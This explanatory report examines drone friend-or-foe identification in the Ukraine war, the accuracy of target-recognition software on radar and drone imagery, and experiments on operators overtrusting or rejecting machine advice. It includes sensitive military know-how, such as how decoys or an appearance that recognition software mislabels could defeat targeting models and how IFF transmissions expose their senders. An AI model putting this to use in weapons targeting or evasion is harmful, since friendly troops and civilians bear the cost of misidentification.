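The mix of tanks can also change within hours, for example when a friendly brigade breaks through into the area. The markings and the software stay the same, and a picture of a single tank doesn't show that the chance of error has risen sevenfold. Someone who knows where the brigade went has to restrict the software or switch it off.

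### Why a second identical drone adds little

One remedy is to send a second drone and attack only if neither drone finds a friendly marking. If the two drones' errors were independent, both would miss the marking on 9 per cent of friendly tanks (0.30 × 0.30), and the friendly share of nominations in the mixed area would fall from 23.4 per cent to under 9 per cent.

The mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose mud hides the marking on 25 of every 100 friendly tanks from any camera, and a drone misses the marking on another 5 by chance, perhaps because of a blurred frame. A second drone corrects nearly all of the 5 chance errors but none of the 25 caused by mud. The friendly share then falls only to about 20.5 per cent, and a hundred more drones would hardly lower it further. Their hundred matching reports, however, could easily give a commander false confidence.

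Identical drones also run the same model, so if its training pictures lacked a certain sign, they will all miss it. A second check helps more if it can fail for different reasons than the first. A drone that flies low past the side of the tank may find paint that is invisible from above. A radio call to the nearest friendly brigade can also fail, but it doesn't depend on whether mud covers the turret.

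### Radio replies and position reports

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems use a coded radio exchange instead of painted markings. In a typical design, the attacker's set transmits a random number. A friendly platform's set combines the number with a secret key and sends back the result, which the attacker's set checks. An enemy can't reuse a recorded answer because the number changes each time. *Development of the “friend-or-foe” identification system on the basis of programmable radiomodems* (Hulianytskyi, Ogurtsov and Korolyov) discusses such a system for aircraft and drones, with modern cryptography and backup radio channels.

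How much silence reveals depends on how many friends carry a working set. If nine friendly tanks in ten have one and enemy tanks never answer, silence multiplies the odds that a tank is hostile by ten. If only one in ten has one, silence multiplies the odds by 1.1, which is almost worthless. (These figures are invented too.)

Small drones and infantry often carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) set. A set costs money, adds weight and drains the battery, so it is hard to justify on a drone that will explode on its first flight. For an attack on the ground, the drone would need a set that sends a challenge signal, and every friendly tank and soldier below would need one that replies. The enemy may also recover a working cryptographic key from any set lost near the front, unless the key is protected or can be cancelled quickly.

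With position tracking, a vehicle finds its own position, usually by satellite, and reports it to a shared map such as Ukraine's Delta, where a person or a program can compare it with the target's position. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so a report that is two minutes old can be a kilometre out. The map may then show nothing where a friendly tank now stands, or show a friendly tank where an enemy one has since arrived. Jamming can block the satellite signal, the report, or both.

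Every transmission can also help the enemy find the sender. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) reports the makers' claim that their device lets Ukrainian operators watch Russian drones' video live. An IFF reply is far shorter than a video feed, but direction-finding equipment may still locate its source. Soldiers hiding in a wood therefore have good reason to switch off the device that would protect them from their own side's drones.

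Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, they make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The enemy can't jam them by radio, but a friendly gunner can't check their identity by radio either unless they carry a separate transmitter, so he depends on the pilot to report the flight.

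### Friend-or-foe identification for drones

Most of the recent work on drone IFF aims to stop armies from destroying their own drones. It does little to protect a tank that a drone is about to attack, but it is the best source on how identification works when thousands of similar machines share a battlefield.

Crews make a very large number of these decisions. The Insider reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, compared with 2,518 in March 2025. If one interception in 100 hit a Ukrainian drone by mistake (an invented rate), Ukraine would have lost over 300 of its own drones that month. 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, blames mistaken attacks on Ukrainian drones partly on how little time crews have to identify a target. He adds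 that pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft.

UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"* (roughly, "Ukrainian fighters destroy their own drones to be on the safe side") summarises interviews by Business Insider in which soldiers describe shooting at any drone they notice, jamming every frequency, or cutting fibre-optic cables. Everyone in one unit carries scissors to cut the cables. Mykyta Rozhkov, of the drone maker Frontline Robotics, said it may be better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away.

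His advice is reasonable, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under four seconds. *Contingency Clarification Protocols for Reliable Counter-Drone Operation* (2023) describes simulations in which a defender queries a drone of uncertain identity before acting. The query took a few seconds. A defender has time for that when the drone is two kilometres away, but at 100 metres the delay would probably be fatal.

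Mistaking an enemy weapon for a friendly one can also kill people. In January 2024, a drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cite preliminary reports that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base.

Ukraine's main remedy is UA DroneID, which the volunteer organization Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs developed with two ministries. A drone with the system sends its position and mission data to Delta, where air defence and jamming crews can find it on their map. Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?* says the system is meant to identify friend or foe reliably and so reduce losses to friendly jammers and air defence. According to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*, units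 previously coordinated flights in chat groups, and friendly fire, including jamming, accounted for up to 50 per cent of downed drones. Aerorozvidka claims that friendly-fire cases fell by about 90 per cent after the rollout, which began in 2023.

Those figures come from the project itself, with no explanation of how they were counted. They are also hard to reconcile with Rozhkov's statement, reported in May 2026, that friendly fire and friendly jamming remain among the main causes of equipment losses at the front. Both could be true if the 90 per cent applies only to units and drones that use the system. When the developers presented it in 2025, more than 15 manufacturers had integrated it and dozens more were joining, so many drones still lacked it. The developers also listed physical protection of captured modules among their next steps, so captured modules were still a risk.

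A third-hand figure from Israel suggests that the problem isn't limited to Ukraine. A May 2024 article from The War Zone, which iSideWith reposted, quotes a US Marine officer as saying that 40 per cent of the drones Israel knocked out were friendly.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Moscow Times, reported in April 2026 that Russian air defence teams also often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones and fire at anything in the air. Some then present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. SOFX's *Russia Tests New Drone IFF System for Military and Civilian Use* (2025) reports that the Russian state company Rosel had announced tests of a drone IFF device a year earlier. Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* says the device weighs at most 90 grams and has a range of up to 100 kilometres. The device responds to the same stations that identify Russian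 military aircraft. Yaroslav Honchar, who heads Aerorozvidka, thinks its main purpose is to keep drones and aircraft apart, and he warns that IFF can make a drone easier to detect.

Researchers have also tried to make identification messages harder to fake. Civilian drones broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID, but its standards don't specify how a receiver should check that a message is genuine. An attacker can invent a message, replay an old one, or relay a real one from elsewhere. In *TBRD*, Veara, Moy and Jain (2025) add a short code to each message and have the drone release the key for checking it slightly later, when it is too late to forge the message. This halved the extra data and cut computing time by a factor of 100 compared with digital signatures. They tested the method's security in a simulated mission with four drones. The method suits a cheap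 drone's processor, but in a war the enemy could also read the broadcast and locate the drone.

Lassfolk and Kari (2025), in *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, address drones that need to stay hidden. They expect swarms to combine drones with different abilities from several countries, while people set the objectives and supervise. Each ally would need a way to recognise the others' drones. If the allies all shared one key, a single captured drone could expose the whole coalition. If they used separate keys, they would have to exchange updates during the fighting, over the radio links that the enemy is trying to jam.

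## What tests of target-recognition software show

Radio identification covers only friendly forces that carry a working set, so the software in a drone mostly has to classify vehicles from images. Researchers have tested such software on pictures of military vehicles since the 1990s. In the most widely used test, the software is about 99% accurate. In a newer test, accuracy fell below 25% when the pictures came from different places than the training pictures.

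### Near-perfect scores on MSTAR

The best-known test uses MSTAR, a set of radar images that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. An aircraft took them with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud and combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path into one sharp picture. Metal corners show up as bright dots, vehicles cast dark radar shadows, and the ground forms a grainy texture called clutter, so the images look little like photographs.

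The usual version of the dataset has ten classes, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks and the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers. Shaya (2026) describes the standard split in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* A model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees, then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

The training and test halves are very similar. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists only 14 vehicles behind the images, and each one appears in both halves. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the same T-62 again, on similar flat grassland and from an angle two degrees lower, which is easier than recognising a T-62 that was not in the training images.

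Researchers have also made harder versions of the test. One changes the depression angle for three of the vehicles. In results compiled by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, accuracy averaged 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees and 76.32 per cent at 45 degrees. Random guessing among three vehicles would give about 33 per cent. Another version changes the vehicle's configuration, for example by adding or removing fuel drums. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 98.36 per cent accuracy for one network after such changes.

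These figures are now mostly of historical interest. A missing fuel drum changes a tank's outline far less than the mesh cages that now cover turrets in Ukraine, and images from the 1990s contain no such cages. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also found more than 33 versions of the harder tests in use, which makes the scores hard to compare.

### Recognition from the background

When the test images closely resemble the training images, a model can score well without relying on the vehicle. Shaya credits this finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods reached high MSTAR scores by using the background clutter.

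Software can use grass to identify a vehicle's type if each type stood on slightly different ground. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 under one collection and the other types under a second, so any difference between the two collections helps separate those three from the rest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect the radar echo. The records that might establish the cause aren't public.

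To measure the effect, Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on these frames. The network identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This shows that a network can often identify the vehicle type from the ground alone, but one that sees the whole image might still ignore the ground.

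To check that, researchers hide parts of the image from a trained network. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, found that hiding the clutter cut accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27 per cent. Some of the fall from hiding the clutter may have occurred because the network had never seen a vehicle on a blank background in training. Geng and colleagues largely avoided this problem by swapping in other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

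Li and colleagues went further and calculated how much each part of the image contributes. They split each image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), replaced some parts with faint noise, and recorded v, the raw number that the network gave the correct class. The contribution of the clutter is the amount it adds to v, averaged over every order in which one could put the three parts back:

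contribution of C = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Across eight networks, background clutter such as grass accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution to classification, as measured by Shapley values. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.19 per cent, also had the highest clutter share, so choosing a model by accuracy alone would have selected the one that relied most on the background.

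A test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar dataset, shows how this harms recognition when the location changes. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory site, an urban area and woodland.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
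| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground next to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background improved accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points. Even then, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent, so reliance on the background explains only part of the loss. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* that surroundings also change the radar echo from the vehicle itself. They describe robust recognition for practical use as "still far from being solved".

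### Unfamiliar angles

Shaya also tested changes of angle on ATRNet-STAR, with the same number of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. These results are much worse than the old MSTAR ones, partly because the network had to choose among 40 types instead of three.

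This problem can be worse for a drone whose training images show some vehicles from more angles than others. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on all 40 types at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then tested it at 60 degrees on the other ten. It got 9.0 per cent right, compared with 22.4 per cent when its training had included no images from that angle. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images as one of the 30 types. The network had apparently learned to associate the steep view with those types, because only they had appeared at 60 degrees in training.

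Something similar could happen to an army whose footage from above shows mostly enemy vehicles. The first time its drones film one of its own rarer vehicles from above, the software may label it as a common enemy type. Shaya calls such errors confident, but did not measure confidence scores. The paper also suggests a simple precaution. Since the viewing angle is usually known, the system can pass an image to an analyst whenever its training images of a likely vehicle type include none from a close enough angle.

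### Tests on drone video and thermal images

Small attack drones carry cameras, so tests on ordinary and thermal video are closer to their task. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) cut 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and labelled them by function, such as "military truck" or "self-propelled artillery". They tested a general-purpose model that matches pictures with words, without training it further. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the differences to video quality. The sample is small, and because the videos are public, the model may have been trained on them.

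Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested models on footage that no public model could have trained on. They took 3,316 frames from 80 videos that a European defence project recorded in France and Norway, partly in snow. The vehicles included the T-62, T-72, BMP-1 and MT-LB. The models had to draw a box around each person and vehicle. They were scored on average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects and draws fewer wrong boxes. A perfect score is 100, and the best model scored 29.3. When the boxes had to fit more closely, no model reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

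The low scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a box could count as badly placed for leaving out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter to an operator. Still, the study shows how narrowly training can help. Further training on drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one model's score for aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score for ground views from 26.9 to 18.9. The study can't separate the effects of place, season and viewpoint, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

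In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes, including "tank", "soldier" and "radar". Average precision ranged from 60 to 70 out of 100. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the result does not show how well the model would work in a new place. The "thermal" pictures were ordinary photographs that the researchers had turned grey and recoloured, so they lacked the heat information that a real thermal camera records, such as the warmth of an engine.

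*YOLOatr* (2025) uses real thermal footage from a US Army dataset of about 367,200 frames, showing vehicles and people by day and night. The researchers set up one test in which the training and test images come from the same distances, and a harder one in which the model trains on images taken at short range and has to recognise vehicles further away. The harder test is much more useful to weapons buyers, because a drone's maker can seldom control the range at which the drone first detects a vehicle.

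Most of these tests show little about how well the software distinguishes similar types of vehicle. Liezenga and colleagues merged all vehicles into one class, so mistaking a T-72 for a lorry would still count as correct. Shuvo and colleagues use a single class for tanks. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) collects 18,421 frames from Telegram, X and YouTube, and sorts the vehicles into three classes: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks.

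None of these tests measures whether a model can tell which side equipment belongs to, so a model could get a perfect score on any of them and still nominate every friendly T-72 as a target.

### Calibration

A model can be inaccurate and still fairly safe to use if its confidence scores drop when it is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the objects it labels with a score near 0.8 should have the right label.

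To measure this, testers sort a model's answers into bands by score, compare the average score in each band with the share of right answers, and average the differences:

calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share right_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average score of 0.95, of which 90 per cent are right, and 400 with an average score of 0.70, of which half are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.11. (These numbers are invented.)

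The most widely repeated military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, as saying the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried a summary that December. According to flyingpenguin's *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test*, a blog post that quotes the Defense One article, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost straight above.

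The story is genuine, but it rests only on General Simpson's spoken remarks, with no sample size or published test report. His phrase could mean that the average confidence score was 0.9, or that the program was highly confident in nine cases out of ten. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data. Shaya's measurements make a large fall in accuracy after such a change of angle plausible.

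If the scores really were around 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have let most of the mistakes through. High scores on mistakes matter more for a weapon than the low accuracy does, because they don't give the operator the reason to look again that a score of 0.3 would.

Temperature scaling is a simple but partial remedy for overconfident scores. Before the softmax step, the software divides every raw number by a constant, T. With T = 2, the raw numbers 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and tractor become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence score for "tank" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers choose T so that the scores match the model's accuracy on pictures whose right answers they know. The scores then better reflect how often the model is right, but the order of the classes doesn't change, so the model still makes the same mistakes.

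The correction works only in conditions like those in the pictures used to choose T. If engineers calibrate a model on summer footage, its scores may be far too high in snow.

### Decoys, camouflage and altered appearance

Snow and unfamiliar angles cause accidental errors, but an enemy can also cause errors deliberately by making a dummy look like a tank or a tank look like something else. Armies fooled human observers this way long before anyone used recognition software.

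MSTAR scores barely measure how well models handle decoys. The collection contains one decoy, a simple geometric object called SLICY, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that the vast majority of papers leave it out. Without it, every test image shows a vehicle on the list, so the test doesn't check whether a model can reject anything else. Some researchers have tested models that can reject unfamiliar objects, but a good decoy is designed to look like a vehicle on the list.

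Camouflage can keep software from detecting a vehicle, and software can't classify a vehicle it hasn't detected. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test here. The researchers covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with black bars, missing patches, and simulated rain and snow. They conclude that developers should include partly hidden vehicles in training. A real camouflage net is probably harder for software to handle, since it also changes the outline and texture of what remains visible.

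The open literature contains few good measurements of deliberate deception. The closest figure comes from Geng and colleagues, who swapped the clutter around the vehicle and saw accuracy fall to between 50 and 60 per cent, even though the vehicle itself was unchanged. Li and colleagues, who measured the clutter's contribution, also cite research in which small changes to a target's appearance affected a network's output.

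Average accuracy is also a poor guide because an enemy can choose how its tanks look. Suppose a model mislabels one in 100 of the ways a tank can look. It misses one tank in 100 if these appearances occur by chance, but it may miss nearly all of them if the enemy discovers an appearance it mislabels and uses it on every tank. A commander might respond by lowering the confidence threshold or adding "truck" to the list of targets, which would put real trucks at greater risk.

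### What more combat footage can fix

Ukraine has far more relevant footage than any of these tests used, and is sharing it. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system for allies to train software on the country's war data. The data include millions of hours of video, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. By March, Fedorov was offering millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

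Western companies have begun to use combat footage from Ukraine. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that more than 500,000 hours of drone footage went into a training set for NATO and Ukrainian users. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, identifies the company as Enabled Intelligence. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's training platform. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 British firms can train models there, but the data must stay on the platform.

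There is good reason to expect training on combat video to help. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military footage is still crucial, and combat video shows the mud, smoke, damage and turret cages that older collections lack. More training images also improve accuracy under familiar conditions. Shaya's network reached 90.8 per cent on the standard ATRNet-STAR test with a limited number of training images, while a network of the same family trained on all of them reached 96.0 per cent, according to the dataset's creators. The second network's error rate was less than half the first's, although other differences in training may account for some of the gap.

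But the number of hours overstates how much a model can learn. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours contain 54 billion frames, most of them nearly identical to the one before. People must also label the frames used for ordinary training. The 5 million frames open to British firms equal only about 46 hours of continuous video, though they are probably much more useful for training than that if they come from thousands of different flights.

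Training on more images can strengthen a model's reliance on the background. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR, compared with 73.3 per cent for the network that had first trained on photographs. On whole images of the new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, it scored only 16.8 per cent. One collection of radar images is limited evidence about drone video.

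A model trained to recognise allegiance could learn the same shortcut. Attack drones mostly film enemy vehicles on enemy-held ground. A model trained on that footage might learn that tanks beside certain tree lines or trench patterns are Russian. It would score well until a Ukrainian brigade captured the position, and then it could label Ukrainian tanks there as Russian. Preventing this would require many pictures of each side's tanks in the same places, labelled by people who knew which unit each tank belonged to.

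*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) repeats the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that systems trained on Avengers data help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. This figure is the share of enemy targets that the software helped to identify. It doesn't measure accuracy, because it leaves out how many civilian or friendly vehicles the software also marked as targets.

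More footage reduces some errors and leaves others untouched.

| Error | Would more labelled footage reduce it? |
|---|---|
| The software misses a tank in snow or from an unfamiliar angle | Yes, if the footage includes snow or that angle |
| It labels a combine harvester as a tank | Yes, with pictures of harvesters and a class for them |
| It relies on the ground around the vehicle | Yes, if the footage shows each type in many places |
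| It misses a tank with a new kind of cage or disguise | Only once somebody has filmed and labelled enough of them |
| It misclassifies a tank that is only a few pixels wide | A little, but flying closer helps more |
| It nominates a friendly T-72 with mud over its markings | No |
| It attacks a crew that has just surrendered by radio | No |

In the last two cases the image doesn't contain the answer.

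Developers can estimate how much of a system's error more data would remove by training it on larger and larger sets and plotting the results. Suppose the error follows this formula, where N is the number of training pictures:

error = 10% + 2,000% ÷ √N

In an invented example, a model's error rate is 30 per cent with 10,000 training pictures, 12 per cent with a million and 11.4 per cent with two million. No number of pictures would bring it below 10 per cent. Real error curves often flatten in a similar way. If experienced analysts make the same mistakes on the same images, the remaining 10 per cent probably comes from the images rather than the model.

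## What experiments show about people who check a machine's identification

A person who approves each target can make the wrong decision even when the image contains the answer, because they may trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. For example, a drone operator might approve an attack on a bus because the software labelled it a tank, or overlook a tank because the software drew no box around it. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are a well-known military case of automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

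### How accurate people are without an aid

A person's check on a machine's identification is of little use if the person can't identify the target alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using a guide that showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. In five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. The public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

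The task was also easier in one respect than identifying a tank in Ukraine, because each side had its own shape of aircraft.

Expectations also affect people's judgement. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When told to expect a threat, the reservists reported more enemies but did not get significantly better at recognising real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this effect was marginal. Ramos's platoon may have made the same kind of mistake.

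In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) list stress, lack of sleep, emotion and poor training among the main causes of past friendly fire. They argue that soldiers need training to keep their expectations from biasing their judgement, as well as training in recognition.

### When a person should overrule the software

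Suppose that software nominates 1,000 vehicles as enemy tanks and is right about 950 of them. A person then checks each one and, working alone, would judge 80 per cent of them correctly. If the person's mistakes are independent of the software's, three ways of checking give these results (the figures are invented):

| What the checker does | Wrong targets stopped, of 50 | Right targets refused, of 950 |
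|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows his own eyes | 40 | 190 |
| Gives way in two disagreements out of three | 13 | 63 |

The checker and the software disagree about 230 vehicles, and the software is right about 190 of them, or 83 per cent. More generally, if a person is right with probability *p* and the software with probability *q*, and there are only two possible answers, then:

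chance that the software is right when they disagree = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When a checker and the software disagree, the software is right more than half the time if it is more accurate than the checker. Giving way is then usually correct, but a checker who always gives way stops none of the software's mistakes. To improve on the software without refusing many real targets, a checker has to know when the software is likely to be wrong, or have information that the software lacks.

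Refusing 190 enemy tanks to spare 40 other vehicles may still be right if the 40 are buses full of people. But a commander who loses that many targets will probably press the checker to approve more. Checking the 230 disputed vehicles a second time would lose fewer targets than refusing them all.

### Following wrong advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled a simulated drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They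 answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

| | 135 students | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

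The volunteers ended up being right less than half the time. This can happen because a random adviser is usually wrong when it disagrees with someone who is usually right. If someone who was right 65 per cent of the time gave way at every disagreement, they would be right in only 35 per cent of those cases.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. That is a little harsh, because although the robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, nobody told them how often it did or whether any answer had been right. They were also unsure of their own memory, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, deferring to it would have improved their accuracy.

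The robot's agreement had a more worrying effect. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the agreement was random. An operator who mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy one may therefore become more confident when the software makes the same mistake, and see no reason to call the nearest brigade.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students trusted a life-sized robot in the room no more than a projection of it. Online volunteers changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its advice in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid. A plain label on a drone operator's screen could be almost as persuasive. More reassuringly, participants deferred to the machine less often when they had first identified the people on the ground as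 civilians.

People deferred less often in the aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the West Point study later took its comparison group from this survey. After the practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, usually with advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The advice was right or wrong at random. When people received advice, they changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

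Horowitz and Kahn found that the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which was measured from quiz questions, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Someone who has used a chatbot a few times may trust it because they have often seen it succeed and have seen few of its mistakes.

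The low rate for experts is uncertain because few participants scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This suggests that knowing more about AI helps people choose which advice to follow, and that choosing well matters more than following less advice.

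The cadets did better than the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates in rounds with wrong advice were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

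These figures understate how often people abandon a right answer, because they include participants who were already wrong when the wrong advice arrived. If the cadets started out right as often as they did during practice (77 per cent of the time), they gave up a right answer in roughly 11 per cent of the cases where they had one (8.3 ÷ 0.77).

Neither group deferred much more to AI than to people. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with advice from a human analyst. The public did so in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. The experiment seems to have measured deference to advice in general, so "automation bias" may be a slightly misleading name for it. If so, an army wouldn't solve the problem by having a human analyst relay the identification.

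### Rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice from the AI in 45.1 per cent of the easier rounds, and the cadets did so in 44.4 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias, but their figures don't support this.

When a cadet was right, the AI agreed and he kept his answer, the paper apparently counted this as rejecting the AI's advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 easier rounds with advice. The paper's percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they must cover nearly all of these, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Since the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, most of the "rejections" were probably agreements.

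People sometimes reject good advice, and experiments on a device for identifying soldiers offer a better way to measure this. Bryant summarises the experiments, which are by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. The device is a form of IFF in which a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies.

If half the figures a soldier meets are friends, half are enemies, and a friend's identification device fails to reply one time in five, then one silent figure in six is a friend. A soldier who shoots at every silent figure relies on the device too much, while one who is no more ready to shoot at a silent figure than he would be without the device relies on it too little.

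To tell these apart, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can distinguish friends from enemies (sensitivity) from how willing they are to shoot (response bias). A standard measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A soldier who shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 20 per cent of friends has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. A second soldier who shoots 80 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends has the same d′, so he distinguishes friend from enemy equally well but is more cautious. The researchers calculated the ideal degree of caution from the mix of targets and the points for each outcome, then compared it with how participants behaved.

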